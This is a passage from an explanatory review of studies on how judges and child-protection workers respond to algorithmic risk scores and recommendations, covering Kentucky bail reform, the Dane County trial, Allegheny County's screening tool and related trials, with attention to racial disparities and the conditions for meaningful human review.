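Kentucky made this change in 2011. Its pretrial officers scored each defendant with a checklist of 12 yes-or-no questions. For example, a pending case added 7 points and a prior felony conviction added 1. Totals of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. The officer then described the case to a judge by phone and could mention the risk level, but not the points.

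On June 8, 2011, a state law added a recommendation of no money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for people at high risk, and the scoring stayed the same. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a brief reason, such as "flight risk". The change lets researchers compare describing a risk with prescribing an action, as in the crisis hotline experiment by Adam and colleagues, but with real judges and defendants.

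The state recommended release for scores below 14, which covered about 90 percent of cases, although judges had been releasing only 32 percent of defendants without money bail. To match existing practice, the state would have had to set the cutoff at 4. The same scores could have been used with either cutoff, so choosing one was a policy decision.

Albright first compared cases over time. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose from 31 percent to about 46 percent. The share did not rise similarly among high-risk defendants. The law also required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for some minor offences, so Albright left those offences out of the comparison.

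The second comparison concerns people near the cutoff. Defendants with 13 and 14 points had almost the same score, but after the law only those with 13 had a recommendation of release. Judges also heard "moderate" for defendants with 13 points and "high" for those with 14, and those with 14 were more likely to have a felony conviction. These last two differences existed before the law, so Albright measured the gap at the cutoff before and after the law and took the difference. The table shows how much more often people just below each cutoff avoided money bail than people just above it.

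| Cutoff | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk (13 and 14 points) | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Low to moderate risk (5 and 6 points) | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

The 6.2 percentage points may overstate the effect of the recommendation, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Some judges may have been hearing it for the first time. The lower cutoff helps correct for this, because people on both sides of it got the same recommendation. The gap there before the law was about 80 percent of the gap afterwards, which suggests that judges were already using the risk level in about 80 percent of cases. Allowing for the other 20 percent, Albright puts the effect of the recommendation between 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points. Among defendants who scored 14 points, 16 percent avoided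 money bail, so the recommendation increased that share by roughly 30 to 40 percent.

The 80 percent estimate is rough because it relies on less than three months of data from before the law. Albright therefore also looked at people arrested for minor offences who had no risk factors at all. A "low risk" label would have given a judge little new information about them. The share released without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 percent.

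In an earlier version of the paper, Albright (2024) estimated the effect near the cutoff at 50 percent, and McKay's article repeats that figure. The 2025 range is better because it allows for judges who had not previously considered the risk level.

The results are hard to explain if recommendations only convey information. Judges may have followed them for cover, out of respect for the legislature's wishes, or because agreeing was easier than giving a reason for disagreeing. Albright's data cannot separate these motives. The effect does not seem limited to Kentucky. Albright cites a study by David Hausman in which release rates at the US immigration enforcement agency fell by half after it removed release recommendations from its risk assessment, although the agency changed its predictions at the same time.

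A rise in release without money bail may also produce a smaller rise in release overall. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018), a legal organisation, found that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration. Kentucky's release rate rose by 4 percentage points, but could have risen by 37 if judges had followed the recommendations. This is compatible with Albright's finding, because many people who no longer had to pay would have paid and gone home anyway. If about a quarter of those people would otherwise have stayed in jail, a 15-point rise in release without money bail would raise overall release by about 4 points. This comparison is rough, because the two analyses also cover different sets of cases.

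### Why white defendants gained more

Before the law took effect, similar shares of low- and moderate-risk white and Black defendants avoided money bail (31 and 30 percent). Afterwards, judges were more likely to override a recommendation to release when the defendant was Black, even among defendants with the same score. In the 2024 version, Albright estimated that the recommendation raised the rate of release without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants.

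Most of this difference arose because judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation. Black people make up less than 5 percent of defendants in over half of Kentucky's counties, but more than 30 percent in a few. When Albright accounted for differences in how individual judges responded to the recommendation, the racial difference in its effect shrank by three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant.

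A hypothetical example shows how a statewide gap can open even if every judge treats both groups alike:

| | White defendants | Black defendants | Rise in release without money bail |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | 950 | 50 | 18 points for everyone |
| Second judge | 600 | 400 | 6 points for everyone |
| Both judges together | 1,550 | 450 | 13.4 points for white defendants, 7.3 for Black defendants |

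Neither judge discriminates in responding to the recommendation, but white defendants gain 6 points more because most of them appear before the judge who follows it more often.

Albright suggests that judges in more racially mixed places may expect the recommendation to give them less protection from criticism. This explanation is hard to test. The pattern remained after Albright accounted for judges' experience, elections and local crime, but it lost statistical significance after accounting for whether a county was rural. The April 2025 version omits the race analysis, so the finding is less secure than the main result, though it agrees with Megan Stevenson's earlier finding that judges with more white defendants became more lenient after the law.

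Kentucky changed its oversight design but not the model, so an audit of the scores would have shown no change. Yet final decisions changed a great deal, and a racial gap opened among people with the same score. Black defendants also had higher scores on average, so some gap would have existed even if judges had always followed the recommendation. Albright calculates that this gap would have been 3.3 points across all cases, compared with the actual 9.3. Making the scores more equal would not have stopped judges from treating defendants with the same score differently by race.

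Black defendants were more likely to avoid money bail after the change, but they gained less than white defendants did. Whether bail became fairer therefore depends on whether Black defendants' outcomes are compared with their earlier outcomes or with white defendants' gains. Someone who wants fewer people to pay for their freedom could welcome the law, but someone who wants equal treatment at equal scores would want the state to find out why some judges ignored the law.

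### A randomised trial in Dane County

Dane County, Wisconsin, turned to risk scores partly because of concerns about racial disparities, and agreed to test them in a randomised trial. The county used the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which is based on nine facts about a person's age, current charge and criminal history. It gives separate scores for the risk of missing court and of committing a new crime, and a flag for the risk of violent crime. A second formula combines these with local policy to recommend either cash bail or a signature bond (release on a signed promise to return to court).

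From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court employees calculated the scores for every eligible case but gave the judge a printout only if the case number ended in an even digit. The officials were court commissioners, but the research papers call them judges. Since nobody could choose the case number, the cases with and without a printout should have been similar on average.

The records show how many people misbehaved after a signature bond, but not how many had to pay cash bail needlessly. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows that a randomised trial can still measure how the total of these two errors changes when judges are given risk scores, even though the total itself remains unknown.

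*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports counts for 1,891 cases from the trial's first year, which readers can use to follow the method.

| Decision and result | Without the scores (943 cases) | With the scores (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, missed court | 218 (23.12%) | 221 (23.31%) |
| Signature bond, did not miss court | 487 (51.64%) | 484 (51.05%) |
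| Cash bail | 238 (25.24%) | 243 (25.63%) |

An unknown share of all defendants, q, would attend court on a signature bond. Random assignment makes q the same in both halves of the trial, apart from chance. Without the scores, 51.64 percent of defendants got a signature bond and attended, so the share who paid or sat in jail needlessly must have been q − 51.64. With the scores, it was q − 51.05, an increase of 0.59 points whatever q is. Bad releases also rose, by 0.19 points, so the scores raised total errors by about 0.8 points.

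That is far too small to distinguish from chance. The margin of error is about 7 points in either direction, so these data cannot rule out a useful improvement or a noticeable decline. The method also assumes that the scores affect defendants only through the judge's decision. But a defendant might behave differently just because a judge told him that his score indicated a high risk of fleeing.

Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the judge's decisions with the recommendations in both halves of the trial. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30.1 percent of cases where the judge had not seen it and 24.5 percent where the judge had. The researchers found no significant gain in accuracy from showing the recommendations, whether for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. The overall share of cash bail barely changed because the judge moved towards the recommendations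 in both directions, requiring cash from some people and releasing others without it.

Always following the recommendations would not have helped either. They called for cash bail in more than a third of cases, compared with about a quarter of the judge's decisions. For missed court dates and violent crime, the recommendations alone produced significantly more errors than the judge did, whether or not the judge saw the printout. In particular, they tended to require more cash bail from people who would have behaved without it.

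### Race and gender in Dane County

Imai and colleagues also examined whether the scores changed disparities. The share of each group required to pay cash bail can be calculated from their counts:

| Group | Without the scores | With the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 20.9% | 16.2% |
| Men | 26.4% | 28.2% |
| White defendants | 23.4% | 25.0% |
| Non-white defendants | 27.3% | 26.3% |

The gap between men and women grew from 5.5 to 12 points, while the gap between white and non-white defendants fell from 3.9 to 1.3. Neither change is statistically significant in these simple comparisons, partly because the data include only 400 women.

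Imai and colleagues used a more detailed method that compares people whose behaviour would respond to bail in the same way. They report that the scores appeared to widen the gender difference and had little effect on racial differences. When given the scores, the judge seemed more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards men whom the analysis classed as risky. Gender is not an input to the PSA, so the judge may have used the same advice differently for men and women. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive.

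*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reported the final results after a two-year follow-up. The scores led to modest changes in decisions. Among people with the second-highest score for new crime, for example, signature bonds fell from 58 to 45 percent of cases, while cash bail of up to $500 rose from 19 to 30 percent. But the scores made no significant difference to missed court dates, new crimes, days in jail or racial fairness. The report's summary does not mention gender, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the earlier finding.

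Griffin and colleagues offer two likely explanations. First, the scores did not predict behaviour well in Dane County. People with high scores for missing court missed it only a little more often than people with low scores. Second, bail itself rarely changed what people did. Griffin and colleagues estimate that only about 5 percent of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail, so a score that changed a judge's decision would usually not change a typical defendant's behaviour.

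Before these results were available, the county announced in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019) that from January 2020 it would print the scores for all eligible defendants in custody.

### Which judges improve on the algorithm

Average results can hide large differences between judges. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain. The data came from one US city between October 2016 and March 2020, according to NBER's summary of the research, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

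Angelova and colleagues found that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. Suppose the algorithm recommends releasing 100 people and a judge detains 20 of them. If her overrides are no better than random, those 20 are no more likely to misbehave than the 80 she releases, even if she has sincere reasons for each detention.

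The study compared judges who handled similar cases but released people at different rates to estimate how detained people would have behaved if released, as Ben-Michael and colleagues describe. The earlier example of strict and lenient loan officers used the same approach.

A small group of judges did outperform the algorithm. If a court banned all overrides, it would lose the benefit of these judges' decisions, but encouraging every judge to override more often would mostly add mistakes. A court that could identify the better judges might learn what they notice or ask them to review difficult cases. To identify them, it would need to know how their decisions turned out, not just how often they overrode the algorithm.

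These findings seem to conflict with those from Dane County, where the judge made fewer errors than the recommendations alone. One reason may be that the recommendations there were harsh. Ben-Michael and colleagues count a needless cash bail and a bad release as equal errors. Most people in the county attended court, so a judge more lenient than the recommendations would often be right by this measure, even without insight into individual defendants. Imai and colleagues similarly conclude that the recommendations may be too severe unless a community puts great weight on preventing new crimes.

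Judges' incentives also affect how they use risk scores. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before a competitive partisan election. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct changed little. The election had not made defendants more dangerous, so this fits the idea that judges follow the recommendations to protect themselves when a bad release would hurt them most.

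### Why the results differ

| Place | What judges received | Effect on decisions | Findings on race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | A recommendation to release, added to a known risk level | Release without money bail rose by about 15 points | White defendants gained more than Black defendants with the same score |
| Dane County | Scores and a recommendation in half of cases | Agreement rose by 5.6 points, but the overall rate of cash bail barely changed | No change in racial fairness |
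| Virginia | Risk scores at sentencing | Little or no change in incarceration | Judges could be more lenient to white defendants with the same score |

The Virginia finding on race comes from a study by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, as Albright describes it.

Kentucky's recommendation was for release in 90 percent of cases, so when judges followed it more often, their decisions became more lenient overall. In Dane County, the recommendations were for cash bail in some cases and release in others, and the changes in judges' decisions largely cancelled out. A court cannot expect a risk score to reduce its jail population unless the recommendations are more lenient than its judges.

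The advice was also stronger in Kentucky, where it had the authority of a state law, which may have given judges more protection than a county printout. Kentucky's judges also had less other information, because they decided by phone after a short description from an officer, with no defendant present. Judges in Dane County had a police officer's sworn account and sometimes heard from lawyers about the defendant's job, family or record. Judges probably rely more on advice when they have little other information.

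Another reason is that judges may care about things the model does not predict. Albright cites Stevenson and Doleac's work among studies in which decision-makers responded to scores differently depending on a defendant's age or socioeconomic status. A judge sentencing a 19-year-old might accept that young people reoffend more often but still consider him less to blame than an older man. Her leniency may be a deliberate choice about what punishment is for, even if it looks like a mistake when compared with the score. A more accurate model would not change that choice.

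The findings on race may differ because Kentucky's gap came mostly from differences between judges in counties with different populations. The Dane County trial could not have detected such a gap because it covered a single county, whose officials all drew on the same pool of defendants. To learn whether a new recommendation will affect racial disparities, a state therefore needs to test it in many courts and compare how closely each court follows it.

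## What happened when child-protection workers were given risk scores?

Child-protection workers, like bail judges, have to predict within minutes how people will behave. An agency that dismisses a report of abuse or neglect may leave a child in danger, but an investigation brings a stranger into the home, and a court may later place the child in foster care. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, cite research showing that a Black child in the United States is 88 percent more likely than a white child to go through an investigation before turning 18, and more than twice as likely to enter foster care.

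### From a phone call to a home visit

Rittenhouse and colleagues studied Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. When someone there reports a concern about a child, the report becomes a referral. State law requires the county to investigate certain allegations of abuse. The other referrals, 85 percent of those in the study, mostly allege neglect, and the county chooses which to investigate.

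A call screener reads the allegation and can look up the family's history in county records, including earlier referrals, foster care and arrests. She recommends closing the referral or sending it for investigation, and a supervisor makes the final decision. If the supervisor chooses to investigate, an employee from another office visits the home, speaks to people such as teachers and relatives, and has 60 days to reach a conclusion. In the most serious cases, a court orders the child's removal. Screeners almost never learn what happened to the families, so they have little chance to learn from their mistakes.

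The county believed that its screeners were often choosing the wrong cases. According to WITF's *Computer program aimed at predicting child abuse debated* (2021), a county analysis found that screeners were closing 27 percent of the highest-risk cases and sending 48 percent of the lowest-risk ones for investigation. But a departure from the risk level isn't necessarily a mistake, because a screener may have good reason to close a high-risk case. For example, an investigator might have visited the family the month before, and the new caller might have nothing to add.

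### A score and a default

In August 2016, the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which condenses a family's records into a score from 1 (lowest risk) to 20 (highest). *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes the first version, which contained two models. One predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if the county closed the referral. The other predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years if the county investigated. The screener saw the highest score that either model gave to any child in the referral. If a boy scored 15 for a new report and 17 for foster care, and his sister scored 12 and 9, the screener saw 17.

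Using the highest score among the children tends to raise the scores of large families, because each extra child is another chance of a high score. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that referrals involving Black children tend to include more children. Using the highest score may therefore have widened the racial gap in scores, even though the models did not use race.

The county later dropped the first model, which predicted repeat reports, and kept only the one that predicted foster care. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services explained in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) that high scores for repeat reports could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. For example, a hostile neighbour might report a family many times even though the children are safe.

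The tool also sets a default for the highest scores. In the first version, the county would investigate a referral if any child in it had a foster-care score of 18 or more, unless a supervisor approved closing it. Among referrals the county could choose to close, about 29 percent of children had scores this high. In a later version, the screener sees the words "High Risk Protocol" instead of a number. Supervisors already reviewed screening decisions before the tool arrived, so the default mainly changed their starting point. They now have to make an explicit exception to close a high-scoring referral.

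In 2018 the county added a similar notice that recommends closing low-scoring referrals with no young children. Workers can still investigate these referrals without a supervisor's approval, so the rules make it easier to override the tool to investigate a family than to leave one alone.

### Why two studies of Allegheny seem to conflict

Cheng and colleagues compared workers' decisions with what would have happened if the county had followed the tool automatically. They first reported that workers reduced the gap between Black and white children's investigation rates from 20 to 9 percentage points. A further analysis of corrected data changed these figures. GroupLens' blog post about the research, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, reports that the tool alone would have investigated 68 percent of Black children and 50 percent of white children.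 Workers using the tool investigated 50 percent of Black children and 43 percent of white children.

Rittenhouse and colleagues compared decisions before and after workers got the tool, using about 80,000 referrals from 2010 to 2019. They found that the tool reduced the gap by 3.3 points, from 10.9.

The first study seems to show that workers corrected the tool's bias, while the second seems to show that using the tool made workers' decisions less biased. Both can be right because each compares workers who have the tool with a different alternative. The table shows how many percentage points higher the investigation rate was for Black children, or for referrals involving them. It includes a third study, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), which analysed 23,626 referrals from 2015 to 2017 and is discussed below.

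| Source | Workers before the tool | Workers with the tool | Tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GroupLens (corrected figures) | 9 | 7 | 18 |
| Fogliato and colleagues | 9 | 9 | 15 |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | 10.9 | 7.6 | – |

A tool with a wide racial gap in its ratings can narrow the gap in workers' decisions. Suppose an invented county receives 100 referrals about white children and 100 about Black children, and can investigate 100 of the 200. The tool rates 20 of the referrals about white children and 40 of those about Black children as high risk. The table shows how many of each kind the county investigates.

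| Who decides | White, high risk (20) | White, lower risk (80) | Black, high risk (40) | Black, lower risk (60) | Gap in rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 12 | 32 | 30 | 26 | 12 points |
| Workers with the tool | 17 | 28 | 34 | 21 | 10 points |
| Tool alone | 20 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 20 points |

Before the tool, workers investigated 60 percent of high-risk white referrals and 75 percent of high-risk Black ones. With the tool, they investigate 85 percent of high-risk referrals and 35 percent of the others, regardless of the child's race. The racial gap in overall investigation rates narrows because workers now treat referrals with similar scores alike, but a gap of 10 percentage points remains because more of the Black referrals have high scores. Using the tool alone would produce the widest gap because decisions would depend only on the scores.

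### Where the gap narrowed in Allegheny

Rittenhouse and colleagues found the largest change among referrals scoring 18 to 20, most of which fell under the default. In this group, the racial gap in investigation rates shrank by 6.0 percentage points, from 9.2. Workers investigated more of these referrals than before, and the increase was larger for white children. Across all scores, however, the gap narrowed because the investigation rate fell by about 4 points for Black children and by less than 1 point for white children.

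The racial gap in home removals also narrowed. To separate the tool's effect from other changes in the county, Rittenhouse and colleagues used a comparison group of abuse referrals that state law requires the county to investigate, because the tool could not affect whether these families were investigated. Relative to this group, the racial gap in removals within three months fell by 1.7 percentage points, or about half. This estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level, but a simpler comparison of neglect referrals before and after the tool gives a similar figure of 1.9 points with stronger statistical support. The study's unadjusted figures for 2015 to 2019 show removals falling by about 1.4 points for neglect referrals involving Black children and rising by about 0.5 points for those involving white children. Investigators never see the score, so the tool could affect removals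 only by changing which families they visited.

Year-by-year estimates show that the overall gap in investigations narrowed sharply when the tool was introduced, then partly widened again. Among high-scoring referrals, the improvement lasted. This suggests that a default has a more lasting effect than a score alone. But most of these referrals also had the default, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the default from that of the high score.

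Two of the three researchers, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, built the tool under contract with the county and still work with the county on other projects. They also disclose interests in Social Data Analytics, a consulting company. These ties make independent checks of the results more important, though they do not make the results wrong.

One such check, from Stanford University, was Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019), which examined the tool's effect on accuracy, workload, disparities and consistency. According to Cheng and colleagues' summary, the tool improved accuracy among children the county investigated and may have slightly reduced it among the others. It narrowed the racial gap in investigation rates but may have widened the gap in accuracy.

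Fogliato and colleagues found no change in the racial gap. Investigation rates fell from 68 to 62 percent for referrals involving a Black child and from 59 to 53 percent for other referrals. This finding contradicts Rittenhouse's, since both studies compare the periods before and after the tool was introduced, but it only appears to contradict Cheng's.

The difference may come from the dates and the amount of data. Fogliato's "before" period covers only 19 months and includes a quarter in which Rittenhouse found an unusually small gap. A change of 2 or 3 points would also be hard to detect with Fogliato's sample. Among referrals whose scores called for the default, Fogliato's estimates show a smaller rise in investigations for Black children than for others, as Rittenhouse found, but the difference is not statistically significant.

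### Fewer errors, but a similar gap in errors

A narrower gap in investigations may not be an improvement if it means missing children in danger, so Rittenhouse and colleagues looked for signs of mistakes. They counted a closed referral as a missed case if a child entered foster care within the next six months. They measured needless investigations in two ways, counting those not followed by foster care within six months and, separately, those that confirmed no allegation. The table gives each measure as a share of all neglect referrals for that group.

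| Possible error | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, then foster care | 1.50% | 1.17% | 3.02% | 2.70% |
| Investigated, no foster care | 37.0% | 35.6% | 42.8% | 41.2% |
| Investigated, nothing confirmed | 21.7% | 17.8% | 24.8% | 20.2% |

All three measures improved for both groups, which is good evidence that the county did not narrow the gap by neglecting Black children. The gaps between the groups on these measures changed much less. The racial gap in missed cases was 1.5 points both before and after the tool was introduced. The gap in investigations without foster care fell only from 5.8 to 5.6 points, and the gap in investigations that confirmed nothing fell from 3.1 to 2.4 points.

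The measures are also imperfect. An investigation can help a family even if the child stays at home, and it is then wrong to count it as an error. Among the highest-scoring referrals, investigations without foster care became more common after the tool arrived. Whether this harmed families depends on whether they received useful help or just an unwelcome visit. Officials and courts also decide which children enter foster care. If they remove Black children too readily, the county may have been right to leave some of the "missed" Black families alone.

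### When the screen showed the wrong score

For a time, Allegheny's screeners unknowingly saw some incorrect scores because database queries sometimes returned zeros instead of a family's real history. A family with several past referrals could appear to have none. Fogliato and colleagues, who first reported on the glitch in 2020, used it to test whether screeners followed the tool when it was wrong.

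Workers generally did pay attention to the tool. Among referrals that qualified for the default under their correct scores, the investigation rate rose from 65 to 77 percent after workers began using the tool. Among other referrals, it fell from 61 to 49 percent.

The glitch often stopped the default from appearing when it should have. Workers investigated roughly three in four of these referrals, about the same rate as when the default appeared correctly. They also investigated referrals with scores that were too low more often than referrals with correct scores, after allowing for the type of allegation and the worker who handled the call. These investigations more often led the county to offer services or reopen a case, so the workers had good reason to look further.

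The workers may have been less successful at resisting false alarms. In 41 referrals, the default appeared when it should not have, and workers investigated those referrals more often than similar ones without it. These investigations also seemed less likely to lead to services. That pattern fits over-reliance, but 41 cases are too few to establish it.

The glitch did not occur at random, and neither the county nor the researchers could reproduce it. Families whose histories were dropped from the calculation may have differed from others in ways that were obvious from the phone call. Most errors were also small, with only 10 percent of scores off by more than five points. A worker who should have seen the default usually still saw a fairly high score. The study therefore shows that workers did not follow the tool blindly, but leaves open how they would respond to a badly wrong score.

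The glitch also makes it harder to conclude that the default narrowed the racial gap. If workers investigated high-risk referrals equally often with and without the default, it may have mattered less than the score or the phone call. Alternatively, the referrals without the default may have been more serious in other ways, and workers would have investigated even more of them if it had appeared. The records don't show which explanation is right.

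### What workers knew that the model did not

Workers could still see the correct records during the glitch. Many had also screened referrals before the tool existed, so they knew how to read a family's history without a score. Fogliato and colleagues ask whether people who started the job later would have caught the same errors.

Workers also know what the caller said. GroupLens describes a screener handling a report that parents had used cocaine and left their one-year-old unsupervised. An earlier visit had found a clean house and a mother who had been sober for a year, but the father had recently said he was using drugs again. The tool rated the family as high risk, and the screener decided to investigate. She used the criminal and medical records only to look for evidence of drug abuse and did not count every old entry against the parents. She said that a prison term ten years ago "has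 nothing to do with what's going on today."

Most of the workers interviewed thought the tool scored families with long histories in public systems too high. One said, "if you're poor and you're on welfare, you're gonna score higher" than a similar family with private insurance. The tool's first version used public assistance records, but the county removed them in 2018. A few workers said they deliberately tried to reduce racial disparities, but most described the smaller racial gap as a side effect of considering each family's circumstances.

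The researchers had already told these workers that their decisions were less disparate than the tool's, which may have encouraged flattering explanations. Other evidence shows that workers did not treat Black families more leniently than white families with the same score. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that Black children were 6.4 percentage points more likely than white children with the same score to face investigation before the tool arrived, and about 3.3 points more likely afterwards. Fogliato and colleagues found that workers responded similarly to changes in the score for both groups. Black families had higher scores on average, so the workers' decisions were less disparate than the tool's mainly because workers also considered things other than the score.

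In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) used transcripts of 41 recorded meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, to study how workers talk about scores when making decisions. Teams discussed 207 referrals in these meetings, and the county randomly chose which teams could see a score. The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed a decision.

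Teams noticed very high and very low scores but paid little attention to those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said the tool gave too much weight to the past or left out context, rather than objecting to the tool in principle. Their scepticism is understandable, because even among children with the top score of 20, only 35 percent entered foster care within two years. If entering foster care is the test, a team that treated a 20 as proof of danger would be wrong about most of those children.

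### A trial that followed children to hospital

Foster care and repeat referrals are weak measures of harm because they depend on decisions by officials and callers. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) instead used hospital records to follow 4,681 children in a large Colorado county. Vaithianathan and colleagues had developed the county's tool, and Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein led the research programme that included the trial.

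Teams of about five workers decided which families to investigate. From November 2020 to March 2022, teams could see the risk scores for a randomly chosen group of families but not for the rest, and families stayed in the same group if they were reported again. The tool scored children from 1 to 20, based mainly on past contact with child protection. It did not use the current allegation and set no default decision. Workers could ignore the score, but according to their notes, they consulted it in at least 73 percent of the cases where it was available.

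Children whose teams could see the score had fewer hospital visits of the kinds that researchers associate with abuse or neglect. They had 21 percent fewer admissions for injuries, an average of about 0.13 per child compared with 0.17, though this difference narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.068). The main result, an index combining six types of visit, was 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046). This result deserves some caution because Grimon and Mills had chosen the six types before the trial but not the method of combining them, although several other methods gave similar results.

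Teams with the score chose different families to investigate, but they did not investigate more families overall or more families with high scores. Investigators found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited when the team had the score, compared with 6 percent when it did not. Children whose referrals the teams closed also suffered less harm afterwards, which suggests that the teams had become better at recognising which children were safe.

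Notes from the meetings suggest how a score could help even if nobody followed it. Teams that saw a score were more likely to mention siblings and custody, and to use words such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". Because the score already summarized the family's history, they may have had more time to consider what had changed. The benefits were concentrated in difficult cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes.

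The evidence on disparities is much weaker. Point estimates suggest that gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income shrank by 50 to 80 percent, but none of these changes is statistically distinguishable from zero. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant joint result. Grimon and Mills withdrew that result after finding an error in how the statistical software handled the calculation.

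The trial's most striking racial result was among children with below-average scores. Without the tool, Black children in this group were 60 percentage points more likely than other children to be investigated. With it, the rates were similar. However, the trial included only about 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23. Siblings share a single decision, so there were even fewer independent decisions. The result is encouraging, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

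### Would the tool have done better alone?

No team in the trial handed its decisions over to the tool, because the law did not allow it. Grimon and Mills instead estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest scores, the same share that workers investigated. They used children from the group without the tool and divided them into three kinds of case:

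- Where workers had made the same decision as the tool would have, the child's real hospital record shows the result.
- Where workers had investigated but the tool would not have, the researchers assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the investigation. This favours the tool.
- Where workers had closed the referral but the tool would have investigated, the researchers tried a range of assumptions about how much an investigation would have helped.

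Even though the assumption favoured the tool, the tool alone did no better than workers who had the score. Unless investigations were implausibly effective, workers with the score did slightly better. That difference was not statistically significant, so the comparison does not prove that the workers were better, but it gives no reason to replace them.

The tool alone would also have selected significantly more Hispanic and low-income children for investigation than workers did without it. Workers who had the score produced smaller gaps by race, ethnicity, sex and income than the tool alone would have, although some of these estimates are imprecise.

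Grimon and Mills also considered a rule like Allegheny's, under which the county would investigate the highest-scoring children by default. Without the tool, children with a score of 20 whose referrals the teams closed went on to suffer harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. A default might have protected some of them. When teams could see the score, the figure was only 0.1, so a default would have added little protection. The drop is only marginally significant (p = 0.070), but it suggests that skilled teams can get much of the benefit of a default from seeing the score alone.

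### Other counties, and an effect that faded

A second large trial found that workers did act more often on high scores. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, studied 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. Giving supervisors the score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment.

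Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities, but a trial of this size could easily miss a modest change. Even if half of the referrals had involved Black children, the margin of error for a change in the racial gap would be nearly 6 points for a decision that went each way half the time. That is larger than the 3.3-point change that Rittenhouse found in Allegheny.

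Results were weaker in a large county in the western United States. After the county introduced a tool in December 2021, a technical problem let teams see scores in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, used this accident to estimate the tool's effect. They report that access to scores led teams to investigate fewer low-risk referrals and to send more of the remaining low-risk families to a less intrusive track. These effects were small and faded over time, even though teams consulted the tool more often. The scores made no difference for higher-risk referrals.

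This evidence is weaker than evidence from a trial because Haim and Vaithianathan could not check whether morning and afternoon meetings already differed before the tool was introduced. The timestamps from that period were too unreliable to tell the meetings apart. Morning teams investigated 48 percent of referrals and afternoon teams 37 percent, the opposite of what a tool that reduces investigations would produce by itself. The results for later reports also conflict. In one analysis, the rate of repeat referrals within two years was 3 percentage points lower when teams used the tool, but in another it was 5 points higher.

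The paper offers two explanations for the fading effect. Workers may have absorbed the tool's way of judging risk, in which case their decisions would stay better even without the scores. Or they may have started to disregard the tool, which would mean the county was paying for scores that workers ignored.

The colour of the display may also have mattered. It changed from orange to red when the category changed from "high" to "very high", and teams were more likely to investigate referrals just above that threshold than just below it. Most of the other colour changes had no clear effect. The county had never said that red meant "investigate", but teams may have read it as a recommendation, much as Kentucky's judges responded to a recommendation attached to a risk level they already knew.

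Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that an agency could make the effect last by investigating every high-risk referral unless the team gives a reason not to. This would resemble the default in Allegheny, where the improvement among high-scoring referrals lasted. But the harder such a default is to override, the closer final decisions come to those the tool would make alone. In Allegheny, following the tool alone would have produced a racial gap of 15 to 18 points, wider than the gap in workers' decisions before or after the tool was introduced.

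## What makes human review more than a formality?

A screener in Allegheny County can change what happens to a family because she has heard from the caller, can open the family's records and is allowed to disagree with the tool. Without these, her review would add little. In general, a reviewer needs information the model lacks, time to use it, the skill to judge it, the authority to act on it, and an employer who does not penalise her for disagreeing.

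### What reviewers need

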